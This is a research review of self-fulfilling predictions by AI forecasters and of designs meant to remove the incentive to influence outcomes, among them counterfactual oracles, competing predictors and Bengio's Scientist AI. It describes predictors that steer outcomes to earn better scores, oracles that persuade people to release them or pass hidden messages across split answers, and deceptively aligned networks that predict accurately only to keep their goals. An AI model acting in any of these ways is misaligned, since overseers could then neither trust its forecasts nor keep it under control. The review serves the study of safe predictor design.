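With *L* at 0.4 and a report of 0, the report can miss by at most 0.2 and be at most 1/3 from the fixed point. The petrol forecast reaches both limits. If *L* were 0.1, the report could miss by at most 0.05. Weak influence therefore limits the loss of accuracy, and a slope below 1 also rules out a second fixed point. A forecast can select between very different futures only if people react to it strongly, as in a panic.

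For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best report as close to the truth as desired, if the designer has an upper limit on *L*. However, the incentive for accuracy might have to be millions of times stronger near 2/3 than near 1/2, and they proved that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction with a given *L*. The two-outcome guarantee is therefore of little use for a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens.

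They also simulated 948 random linear reactions with five possible outcomes, scoring forecasts by squared error. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 from the probabilities it produced and 0.15 from the fixed point, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. These are toy reactions, so the averages are weak evidence of how far off real forecasts would be.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that such forecasts are a poor basis for decisions, because the forecaster would revise them on reflection. Anyone who worked out why the newspaper had announced 0 would conclude that the chance was really 20 percent.

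### When training rewards the effect of a prediction

All these results concern a forecaster that minimises its loss, taking into account how its predictions affect the outcome. Training that scores predictions after people have acted on them can produce such a forecaster, but whether it does also depends on how it uses the scores. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of training on the same live outcomes.

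Suppose the newspaper's model announces *p*, and the shortage then either happens or doesn't. Ordinary supervised training treats the outcome as fixed and calculates how a slightly different *p* would have changed the loss. It raises *p* after a shortage and lowers it otherwise. On average this moves *p* towards *f*(*p*), so *p* settles only where the two are equal, at 1/3. The training never calculates how a different announcement would have changed the chance of a shortage. Treutlein and colleagues call this a stop-gradient, because the update calculation stops before it reaches the forecast's effect on the world.

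Reinforcement learning instead samples different announcements from the model and makes those with a lower loss more likely. Announcing 0 gives the lowest average loss, so training moves the model towards announcing 0, even though nobody has told it that its forecasts affect drivers.

Selection can have the same effect without reinforcement learning. If developers run many versions of a training method on live questions and keep the one with the lowest total loss, they will favour methods that influence outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that the network might itself search over possible predictions and choose by expected score. A predictor can also be part of a larger system in which another network makes decisions based on its forecasts. *Predictors as Agents* warns that the predictor could then steer the system to more predictable fixed points, undermining the goal that developers gave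 the decision network.

As Byrnes and janus had argued, pre-training on past text does not reward influence in this way. But reinforcement learning in post-training can reward it when the score depends on what people or computers do after receiving the model's output.

### When repeated retraining drifts to a fixed point

Developers can also lead a model to a self-fulfilling forecast by repeatedly retraining it on the latest results. In the petrol example, suppose they start with a forecast of 0 and each time replace it with the frequency of shortages that followed. The forecast goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.28, 0.312 and 0.325, and its distance from the self-fulfilling forecast of 1/3 shrinks by 60 percent each round. This process does not favour forecasts that make the town more predictable.

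The forecast a predictor settles on can depend on its first forecast. In the bank example, a first forecast of 0.55 drifts down to 0.1 and one of 0.65 drifts up to 0.9, while 0.6 is accurate but unstable. Treutlein and colleagues think this kind of predictor is safer than one that optimises its influence, because its reports are honest and it does not select among fixed points for any purpose. But they consider it less safe than a predictor that is asked only about things it can't influence. Customers can lose money in a bank run even if the forecast drifted there by accident.

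Demski described a similar drift in the comments on a later post. Someone often asks the machine what they will do, and then tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the regularity, and they become even more likely to follow its next predictions. This process reaches a fixed point even though neither the person nor the machine is searching for one.

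Retraining a model on data that its own predictions have influenced can also make it worse. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites research in which routine updating degraded models whose predictions affected the outcome, a particular concern in healthcare. If doctors rely too heavily on a model and developers then retrain it on the resulting records, it raises more false alarms.

### When a model's output returns as training text

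Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, argued that language models are already part of a feedback loop. People publish text that a model wrote or repeat ideas it gave them, and developers train later models on the resulting text. The loop is slow when it depends on new training runs, but Kulveit expected it to speed up as developers updated models more often and gave them live access to the internet.

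Kulveit's example is a model that finds a very good way to explain a formula. Many people learn the explanation from a chatbot, and it spreads to papers and blogs. If the next model has or discovers the same way of producing the explanation, it will predict those documents better, so training will strengthen that computation. Over several generations, training would therefore favour computations whose output had spread. Kulveit stressed that this can happen with pre-training alone and doesn't require the model to have wants or intentions.

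Feedback alone does not necessarily change the text, however. Suppose human writers use some phrase in 2 percent of articles, and each model trains only on text published since the last one. If models reproduce the frequency in their training data exactly, it stays at 2 percent no matter how much of the text they write. If each model instead uses the phrase one percentage point more often than its data, the frequency settles at 3 percent when models write half of the text and at 11 percent when they write nine tenths. The loop amplifies whatever bias the models already have. People can also pick up the models' habits, as in Kulveit's example, which changes the human frequency too.

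The selection Kulveit describes happens between training runs, when people decide what to copy and developers decide what to collect. It is therefore closer to the drift in the petrol example than to a model choosing text for its effects, although it favours output that spreads well.

Experiments confirm that the loop can change models. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) repeatedly trained language models on generated logical expressions, which a program could check for correctness. The output stayed correct but lost variety, to a degree that depended on the share of generated data. Adding fresh data slowed the loss but didn't stop it. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied bias in a loop of this kind and reduced the bias by using a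 reward to choose which outputs to keep.

### When a model reasons its way to a fixed point

A model might take its own influence into account even though training never rewarded it for doing so. Hubinger and colleagues observed that historical text contains no case in which the model's prediction affected the answer, or in which it should have but did not. The text therefore cannot teach the model either to count its influence or to ignore it. But it includes many examples of people reasoning about how forecasts change events, and a model could apply the same reasoning to itself.

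Two days after Demski's story appeared, the LessWrong user John_Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that this was unlikely by default, and offered a prize for a good counterargument. In John_Maxwell's view, the machine might learn that the world contains a thing called the Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat it like any other object. The machine also couldn't base its answer on what it was about to say, because it wouldn't have that information until it had worked out the answer.

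Hubinger replied in the comments that training favours simple networks, and that a network that has to represent itself is simpler if it reuses its prediction machinery for this instead of storing everything twice. John_Maxwell compared this to expecting a file-compression program to be especially good at compressing its own source code. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought training would select networks that find fixed points if predictions could affect the data used to score them, but that a model trained only on unaffected data and then frozen probably would not look for fixed points.

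One reply in the thread gives an example of how a model could reach a fixed point with only a crude representation of itself. Suppose the model represents the box on the user's desk as something that makes whichever self-fulfilling prediction leads to the most paperclips, perhaps because of what people have written about AI. The user asks the box how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how carefully the user protects the records, which depends on what the box says. A low estimate would lead the user to switch from digital storage to paper, which requires paperclips. The model therefore predicts that the box will give a low estimate, and outputs one. This makes its representation of the box accurate, even though the model started with no goal involving paperclips.

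The scenario is far-fetched, but the simpler version is not. A model that can write out its reasoning could solve *p* = 0.2 + 0.4*p* in one line. If someone asked for an accurate public forecast, the model would be right to do so, because announcing 20 percent, the chance when nobody expects a shortage, would raise the chance to 28 percent. The difficulty comes when there are several solutions, because accuracy doesn't determine which one the model gives, so something else in the model must.

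Training on past text doesn't determine how a model will behave when its predictions affect what happens. A participant in the discussion of *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* doubted that any training limited to predictions without effects could guarantee the desired behaviour once predictions do have effects. Researchers have proposed ways to remove the predictions' influence or to keep the model from using it.

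### What happens when people use the forecasts

A medical example shows how an accurate model can do harm. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. The centre trains a model on old records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the best forecasts. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, who have worse forecasts. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it would have helped most.

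An invented example shows why the usual checks might miss this. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and 70 percent of them survive for six months with treatment, against 40 percent of those with fast-growing tumours. The centre then treats only patients whose forecast is above 50 percent, so those with fast-growing tumours go untreated and their survival drops to 20 percent. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting half. It rises from about 0.65 to 0.75 because the extra deaths widen the gap in survival between the two groups, which makes the model look more accurate.

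van Amsterdam and colleagues proved when this happens in a simple setting, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. They then simulated many combinations of survival rates and treatment effects. Harmful models with an undiminished AUC appeared under ordinary conditions, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They used no data from real patients, so the study establishes that the failure is possible and needs no extreme assumptions, but not how often hospitals have caused it.

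Calibration, another common check, compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies. The model in the invented example would fail it, since it gave the untreated group a 40 percent chance of survival and only 20 percent survived. But a model that helped doctors prevent the heart attacks it predicted would also fail. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed treatment in any way that affected outcomes. They recommend randomly giving some clinicians access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of clinicians without access.

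This failure also relates to the choice between fixed points, as the invented numbers illustrate. If the centre treats anyone whose forecast chance of survival is above 30 percent, then forecasts of 40 percent and 20 percent for patients with fast-growing tumours would both come true, because the first leads to treatment and the second does not. The squared-error loss is 0.24 for the 40 percent forecast and 0.16 for the 20 percent forecast, so a model rewarded for accuracy after the fact would do better by forecasting 20 percent, even though more patients would then die.

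People may also adjust to a forecast that has no predictive skill. In *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran experiments in which participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid a dollar more. Yet 41 of 100 people took only the second box, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had determined its contents.

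In a later experiment, the supposed AI predicted in all five rounds that people would take both boxes. Its apparent accuracy rose from 48.5 to 69.3 percent, though its prediction never changed. Part of the rise was ordinary learning, since the second box was always empty and taking both was the sensible response. In written scenarios, predictions by human experts changed people's choices somewhat more than predictions by AI did, so the effect is not specific to AI.

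Few experiments directly test whether a language model would choose a forecast for its effect on the outcome. The experiments by Briesch and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues do not, because they study what happens to a model that trains on generated text. Naito and Shirado's does not either, because their AI made no real predictions. Researchers could test this by giving a model questions like the bank run, where any of several answers would come true if predicted, and checking whether it keeps choosing the most predictable one.

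## Designs meant to remove the incentive to influence outcomes

A forecaster can gain by influencing an outcome only if people hear the forecast, act differently because of it, and then score it against the result. Researchers have proposed designs that hide the forecast, make the forecaster ignore its own effects, ask for a separate forecast for each possible response, or change how forecasts are scored. Each removes the incentive under certain conditions, which are often hard to meet.

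### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pessimistically assumed that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximises its reward, and has at least one possible answer that would persuade people to release it, which would bring it the largest reward. They proposed a counterfactual oracle, which receives a reward only for answers that nobody reads.

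The user asks about something measurable, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle writes an answer. A random process then decides what happens to it. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally there is an erasure, which means that nobody sees the answer and an automatic system waits for the real result and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. The reward is

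reward = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is the scoring rule.

An answer can manipulate people only if someone reads it, and the oracle gets no reward for an answer that is read. It therefore does best by giving its honest expectation of *F* for the case in which its answer stays hidden. In the previous section's petrol example, it would announce 20 percent. That forecast becomes wrong once people read it, but the oracle gains nothing from the error.

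Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the same gap in a small experiment with 26 invented companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the companies' profits range from 0 to 25. If people do see it, a company earns 70 percent of its original figure plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 10 therefore earns 13 after a public forecast of 10. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network only on erasures, where the forecast stays hidden. Its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not, because it kept predicting the profits companies would have earned if nobody had seen the forecast.

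A forecast that ignores the effects of its own publication can be more useful than one that accounts for them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want a forecast that stops being true once they act on it, as happened with the Ebola projections of 2014. Such a forecast is less useful to someone who needs to plan for what will happen after publication.

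Erasures also limit what the oracle can learn. If people hide one answer in 100, the oracle learns from only one question in 100, and people must be able to settle that question without the oracle's answer. For example, an oracle can learn to forecast whether a medical treatment works only if people test the treatment after an erasure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to hide a real answer.

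The design also requires that nobody ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle expects someone to do so, its best forecast is for a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, thought people would often break this rule, because they would still want the answer and might ask again in different words. The training signal would then come from a world that the oracle's other answers had influenced.

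Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a short list of answers that people consider safe. The list keeps the oracle from giving an answer that would get it released. But people read the answer before the oracle is scored, so it can still raise its score by picking a self-fulfilling answer. Splitting a longer answer between two such oracles brings back the danger of release. With 1,024 possible answers, for example, each oracle could supply five of the ten bits needed to specify one. If people can't check the first half before they receive the second, the two halves could form a dangerous message.

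### Conditioning on a number that hides the output

Hubinger and colleagues adapted the counterfactual oracle to text predictors, which people control by conditioning. A user could condition the predictor on a world where everybody ignores its output. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so it might infer that something strange has happened in that world, such as a deceptive AI taking over.

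One proposal is for people to commit in advance to not looking at the model's output if a quantum random number generator produces certain numbers. The prompt then describes this commitment and reports that one of those numbers came up. The model has to accept an unlikely number, but the people in the predicted world behave normally, and no AI can influence a truly random number.

However, the model receives only a report of the number, and an AI could have tampered with the generator or faked the report. Suppose the rule hides one output in 1,000, and the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a hidden malign AI that would fake the number. The earlier formula for malign authors then gives a 9 percent risk. Hiding one output in ten reduces the risk to 0.1 percent, but people lose a tenth of the outputs. Hubinger and colleagues also worried that people in the predicted world might take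 the convenient number as a sign that they were in a simulation and change their behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues were more worried that, even if nobody reads this model's output, another AI might work out what the output would have been, and people might read that AI's prediction. They concluded that the predicted world would probably have to contain no powerful AI at all, and they were generally pessimistic about conditioning on people ignoring the output.

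Another proposal is to ask only about the past, since a prediction can't cause something that has already happened. This requires the model to recognise that it did not exist in the period it is predicting. If similar models did exist then, and the model expects their outputs to match its own, it could still look for an answer that would come true if they all gave it.

### Predictors that ignore their own effects

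Rubi and Johannes call a predictor consequence-aware if it takes its own influence into account when choosing a prediction, and consequence-blind if it never does. A consequence-blind predictor would not need a special question, such as a counterfactual one. But asking a counterfactual question does not guarantee that a predictor is consequence-blind. They compare it to asking someone whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person may choose an answer that will impress their real-life friends, even though the question is about a fictional world.

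As the previous section explained, training on historical data does not determine which kind of predictor developers get. Suppose a model learns to forecast petrol shortages from records that predate its forecasts. One possible predictor gives the chance of a shortage if no forecast is announced. Another gives a forecast that will be accurate once people have heard it, and a third gives the forecast with the best expected score. All three make the same forecasts on the old records, so they receive the same loss. Once a newspaper publishes the forecasts, the first would announce 20 percent, the second 33 percent and the third 0.

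Rubi and Johannes saw some reason to expect honest reporting. A network that maximises its score has to estimate the probabilities and then calculate what to report, whereas an honest one can just report its estimates. The extra calculation never helps on historical data, so training might favour the simpler network. Honesty would still not determine which forecast the predictor gives when several would come true if it gave them.

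Training on historical data also doesn't rule out a predictor that aims to make its past forecasts turn out right. Such a predictor might forecast a shortage and later help cause it if it had the chance.

Rubi and Johannes describe the ideal in terms of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between options. Causal decision theory counts only what an option causes, so a predictor that followed it would ignore the fact that copies of the same model will probably answer as it does. Even if each prediction were scored separately, a predictor that took this into account might accept a slightly worse score now, because its copies would do the same and all of them would gain from easier questions later.

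Causal decision theory alone does not remove the incentive to influence outcomes, because a forecast causes its readers to react. Under "lonely" causal decision theory, the predictor also ignores its influence on other agents. This removes the remaining incentive, since a prediction can change the world only through whoever receives it. Rubi and Johannes wrote that nobody knew how to make training more likely to produce such a predictor.

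A commenter on their post thought oracles would obviously be myopic by default and saw little need to analyse the alternatives. One author replied that myopia was more likely than not, but that nothing in training pushed towards it and no test could confirm it. Another commenter warned that developers would introduce non-myopic behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### When several oracles answer the same question

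Suppose two newspapers each have a counterfactual oracle for petrol shortages. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own forecast but that people will see the other's. If the forecasts are *a* and *b*, then

*a* = 0.2 + 0.4*b* and *b* = 0.2 + 0.4*a*

and the only solution is 1/3 for both, the self-fulfilling forecast that the erasures were supposed to avoid. This does no harm when there is only one such forecast. In the bank example, however, the two oracles could settle on either 10 percent or 90 percent. Rubi and Johannes give a similar case in which OpenAI and DeepMind both ask about semiconductor prices.

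A related problem is that if an oracle predicts what would happen in a world without itself, people in that world might build another oracle to get their answer, and that oracle would in turn predict a world without itself. Having the oracle predict a world in which no oracle can exist would stop this, but nobody knows how to train for it, and such a world may be too different from ours. Predictions about that world might still provide useful alignment research, but they would not provide good policies for delaying AGI.

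Rubi and Johannes also suggest having the oracle predict a world where it has been replaced by a simple oracle that always gives the same probabilities. For example, if the chance of a petrol shortage would be 40 percent after the simple oracle forecast 50 percent, the real oracle would forecast 40 percent. This leaves only one correct answer, and the predicted world is fairly close to the real one, but someone has to choose the simple oracle's probabilities.

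### Two predictors in competition

People can ask what would happen under each action they might take, instead of hiding the forecast. A forecast affects the outcome through the action people choose after seeing it, so announcing a forecast that already assumes a particular action doesn't change what would happen under that action. *Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, studies this approach.

Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent risk without the extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. No forecast can be accurate for these patients, because a forecast of 90 percent triggers the care that lowers their risk to 20 percent, and with a forecast of 20 percent they don't get that care. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 percent, which doesn't trigger the care and leaves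 the patient with a 90 percent risk.

Now suppose the unit asks for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and chooses the action with the lower forecast risk. It can score only the forecast for the action it takes. An honest predictor leads the unit to give the care and has an expected squared-error loss of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. A predictor that falsely forecasts a 95 percent risk with the care leads the unit to withhold it. The unit never scores the false forecast, and the accurate 90 percent forecast without the care has an expected loss of only 0.09.

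Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike lets a decision maker with one predictor always find and take the best action. A rule could favour good outcomes, but its designer would have to specify which outcomes are good, which alignment researchers hoped to avoid by using predictors.

Hudson's solution is to ask two predictors and score each on how much better it does than the other. If their forecasts for the chosen action are *a* and *b*, and the true chance is *q*, the first predictor's expected score under squared error is

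(*b* − *q*)² − (*a* − *q*)²

The second predictor's score is the negative of this, so the game is zero-sum. A single predictor could reduce the *q*(1 − *q*) term in its loss by making the outcome more predictable, but here the term appears in both predictors' losses and cancels. Steering the unit towards an outcome that is easier to predict therefore helps both predictors equally.

The proof also needs a rule for choosing the action, and Hudson's main version considers only the most favourable forecast for each one. The predictors' scores add up to zero, and either predictor can get zero by copying its rival, so both must score zero in any equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own forecasts. If both falsely forecast a 95 percent risk with extra care and one then switches to the true 20 percent, the unit believes the more favourable forecast and gives the care. The accurate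 predictor then scores 0.75² − 0, or about 0.56, so the shared false forecast was not an equilibrium. Exaggerating the benefits of a bad action also fails, because the rival can win by giving the true figure for that action, which leaves the choice unchanged.

In every equilibrium, therefore, both predictors are honest about the best action, and the decision maker takes it. The predictors have no incentive to lie about actions the decision maker doesn't take, but they have only a weak reason to be accurate about them. The decision maker can strengthen that reason by sometimes choosing at random among acceptable actions. Earlier work with a single predictor required giving every action some chance of being chosen, including terrible ones.

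Hudson also proved that a scoring rule must have the zero-sum form if it treats outcomes alike and achieves this kind of honesty for any consistent set of preferences. Incentives for honest conditional forecasts are therefore unlikely to arise by accident, and developers would have to build them in.

The actions also have to be specific. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor can still influence the choice of meal, for example by forecasting that the diner will dislike the expensive dishes. Listing every combination of restaurant and meal could produce a huge number of actions, but the decision maker can eliminate half the list with each comparison, so 1,024 actions take ten comparisons. In another method, a separate predictor forecasts which action the decision maker will choose, and the competing predictors make a single comparison between that action and all the others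 together.

Hudson tested the idea in a toy world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favoured the actions with better forecasts. Hudson deliberately let the model learn from the effect of its forecasts on that choice. Without competition, the model became more accurate about the actions it steered the decision maker towards and less accurate about the others, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving.

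A second experiment began with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Hudson made each model compete against a slightly different version of itself, created by randomly disabling parts of the network. This removed the manipulation faster and more completely than taking away the reward for it.

These results support the mathematics but come from a very small test environment. The main theorem assumes that both predictors have the same correct information, which real models may not have. It also assumes that the predictors optimize only for their scores. Two copies of a model with some other shared goal could deliberately make the same false prediction and each score zero, as they would if both predicted honestly.

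### Forecasts that separate the prediction from the outcome

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, extended conditional forecasting beyond actions. They ask for forecasts conditioned on a variable that separates the prediction from the outcome, meaning that the prediction doesn't affect the outcome once the variable's value is fixed.

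In one Covid-19 example, policy makers impose social distancing if a forecast gives more than a 50 percent chance of many cases, and distancing then prevents them. A high forecast is wrong because it triggers distancing, and a low one is wrong because cases rise without distancing, so no single forecast is correct. But a forecaster can predict many cases without distancing and few with it, and this is correct whatever the policy makers do. This approach fails if the forecast also affects cases in some other way, for example if frightened people stay at home without being told to.

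If people know only which variables influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the separation holds. But Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can still reward a false one. A traffic forecaster might falsely predict a severe jam on a road where traffic is hard to predict, send drivers to a more predictable road, and never be scored on the false forecast. In worse cases, people respond to accurate forecasts by choosing the situation that is harder to predict, and even the forecast that is scored may be false. Their impossibility theorem shows that, without restrictions on how people respond, no ordinary scoring rule meeting a mild technical condition can guarantee correct forecasts.

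They offer two repairs. The first rewards the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision maker, plus a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two actions, so that the forecaster never gains by recommending a worse one. In the intensive care example, the chance of survival is 80 percent with the extra care and 10 percent without it, so the bonus must stay below 0.7. This works when people can measure what they want. But it rewards the forecaster for producing outcomes, and Hubinger and colleagues had already objected that specifying which outcomes are desirable amounts to building an agent.

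The second repair removes the reward for predictability by estimating it from repeated cases. If *n* cases with the same action had an observed frequency *m*, and the forecast was *p*, the estimated loss is

(*p* − *m*)² − *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* − 1)

On average this equals (*p* − *q*)², which measures only the forecast's inaccuracy. Hudson's method cancels the reward by subtracting a rival forecaster's loss. This method needs only one forecaster, but it requires at least two comparable cases for each action. A hospital can collect such cases, but they do not exist for one-off events such as the first release of a superintelligent AI. The method also does not ensure correct forecasts for actions that nobody takes, because an accurate forecaster has no incentive to choose one forecast over another for those actions.

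### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, is leading an attempt to build a powerful predictor with no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, called Scientist AI. It would propose explanations of its data and estimate how likely they are to be true. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that checks an AI agent's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones.

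The 2025 plan borrows directly from counterfactual oracles. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, the system could predict a world where it does not exist or has no effect on anything else. Developers would also keep the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the real world, as Byrnes proposed in 2019.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a more detailed version, which begins by changing the data. A process called contextualization turns most text into records of who said what. "This herb cures cancer" becomes a record that a particular person made that claim on a particular date. Whether the claim is true becomes a separate question, and the predictor must treat its truth as one possible explanation of why the person made it. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded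 to build the system, contrasts this with a language model, which learns which words come next. If the method works, the predictor could learn from a medical forum without repeating the forum's mistakes as facts.

Bengio and colleagues also require training to be consequence-invariant, which means that it may not reward or select a predictor based on what happens after people use its answers. Developers therefore can't choose between saved versions of the model by comparing their errors after release. They may record what happens after release and use it in a later training run, but only as ordinary data.

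This version handles self-fulfilling forecasts differently from the 2025 plan. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system announced each possible forecast. In the petrol example, it would give 0.2 + 0.4*p* for an announcement of *p*. Separate software, which people can inspect, then searches for a forecast that would match the resulting probability and finds 1/3. In the bank example it would find three, and could choose 10 percent because that forecast makes a bank run least likely. Developers still have to choose between futures, but they do so openly by writing the rule for selecting a forecast. The software also withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of serious harm too much.

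The safety argument is that a predictor could cause a disaster only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that such predictors are rare. Bengio and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss, before accounting for training's bias towards some networks over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. To take invented numbers, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both quantities should be small but does not measure them for a real network.

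Much of the system is still at the research stage. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers and says its developers are still building the AI. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing core components at scale. In September, Fortin (2026) reported in *ALL IN 2026* that Canada and Germany would provide up to $300 million to speed up the work. Contextualization remains an open problem. The July paper sets out what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and the research training programme MATS lists it among the projects for new researchers on its page *LawZero*.

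The plan also leaves some older problems unsolved. The proof covers a single predictor, so it does not address the case where several Scientist AIs react to one another's forecasts. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might hold knowledge it can't express in words, which its written explanations would omit. People could also still connect a safe predictor to software that pursues goals, as in Veedrac's paperclip story.

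The main weakness in the safety argument concerns *R*. Almost no random network can write a sentence, yet training routinely finds networks that can. For the argument to hold, dangerous predictors must therefore be rare among the networks that predict well, not just among all networks. But a network with a goal of its own might predict very well as long as that served its goal.

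## Whether training on prediction can produce an agent with its own goals

The most worrying kind of network that predicts well is a deceptively aligned one, which has its own goal and predicts accurately only so that training won't change that goal. Careful conditioning could not make such a model safe, because it would keep its goal whatever the prompt. By contrast, a predictor that imitates a malign AI will stop doing so if the prompt points clearly enough to a human author.

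### Nine things a language model might be

Hubinger and colleagues listed nine structures that might lie behind a language model's abilities:

- a loose collection of heuristics
- a model of which tokens tend to follow which
- a simulator that picks from a repertoire of humans
- an agent that pursues a stand-in for good prediction, such as grammatical text
- an agent that minimises its log loss
- an agent that maximises its accuracy over the long run
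- a deceptive agent trying to gain power
- a general inductor
- a predictive model of the world with fixed, physical cameras

*Conditioning Predictive Models* discards four hypotheses about what a language model might be internally, because it considers only models that could match people at many kinds of mental work. It argues that a collection of heuristics would not be enough, because predicting people takes some ability to search for good plans. A model of token transitions or of single humans would leave out the world that people write about. An agent that cared about grammar would eventually predict worse than one that cared about prediction, and more training should remove the difference.

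The remaining five differ in what they track and in how they turn it into an output:

| Structure | What it tracks | How it picks an output |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-minimising agent | What the training set would contain next, assuming it is in training | Takes the output with the lowest loss |
| Long-run accuracy agent | The prompts it will get over a long period, and their correct continuations | Takes the policy with the best total accuracy, even if some predictions are poor |
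| Deceptive agent | Whatever its goal concerns, such as the number of paperclips | Takes the output that best serves the goal |
| General inductor | All possible sources of its data | Averages their predictions, weighted by how well each source fits |
| Predictor with fixed cameras | One physical process, such as certain websites from 2015 to 2022 | Gives the most likely next observation |

Only the deceptive agent has a goal unrelated to prediction. Any other agent with such a goal would lose accuracy by pursuing it during training, so training would change the agent. The list is incomplete, and a real network could combine several of these structures, for example by planning in some contexts and relying on heuristics in most.

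### Why a simple goal leaves less room for deception

The main argument of the 2023 paper adapts an earlier, much more pessimistic one from *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), in which Hubinger argued that deception is the default outcome of machine learning. He assumed a training task so demanding that a network has to understand exactly what its developers want, and compared three kinds of network that could do well at it. An internally aligned network has the intended goal written into its parameters. A corrigibly aligned network has only a pointer to the goal, as a duckling follows the first thing it sees because that is usually its mother. A deceptively aligned network has some other long-term goal and works out, each time it runs, that for now it should do what training rewards.

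All three behave the same way in training, so which one developers get depends on which networks training tends to favour among those that fit the data equally well. If it favours simple networks, the outcome depends mainly on how much information it takes to specify each one's goal, because all three need the same knowledge of the world and ability to plan.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "satisfy human preferences" takes 1,000 bits to write out and 100 bits to point to, while the simplest long-term goal takes 20. If each extra bit halves a network's chance of being selected, training favours the deceptive network over the one with the pointer by a factor of 2⁸⁰, or about a trillion trillion.

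Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that this advantage disappears if the intended goal is simple too. Nearly all the difficulty of predicting text is in modelling the world, and a deceptive network has to do that too. Once a network has that model, "minimise the log loss" takes very few bits to specify. If it also takes 20 bits, the deceptive network has no advantage.

The path that training takes might matter more than the simplicity of the result. On this version of the argument, a network first acquires rough proxies for the intended goal, such as a detector for gold coins. Later it learns how training works and understands what training rewards better than its proxies capture. A small change to its goals closes this gap, because a network that wants gold coins forever will do whatever training rewards in order to get them later. When the intended goal is as simple as prediction, the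 proxies have time to become accurate before this happens.

Deception also takes computing time, because the network has to work out on every run that cooperating serves its goal. Hubinger thought that favoring fast networks might therefore discourage deception but would produce poor models. In one translation experiment, the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

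Even if the simplicity argument is right, it shows only that the simplest deceptive network has no advantage over an honest one. Hubinger's talk had also cited the large number of possible long-term goals as a reason to expect deception. If 99 of those goals were as simple as prediction, and nothing else in training favored one goal over another, only one network in 100 would be honest.

### The cost of describing the camera

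The goal "minimise the log loss" is also incomplete unless it specifies which data the loss is measured on. A genuine predictor has to extend its model of how the data is collected (the "camera") to unfamiliar cases, such as a world with several possible data streams or with nobody left to collect any. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that extending the model this way might not be simple.

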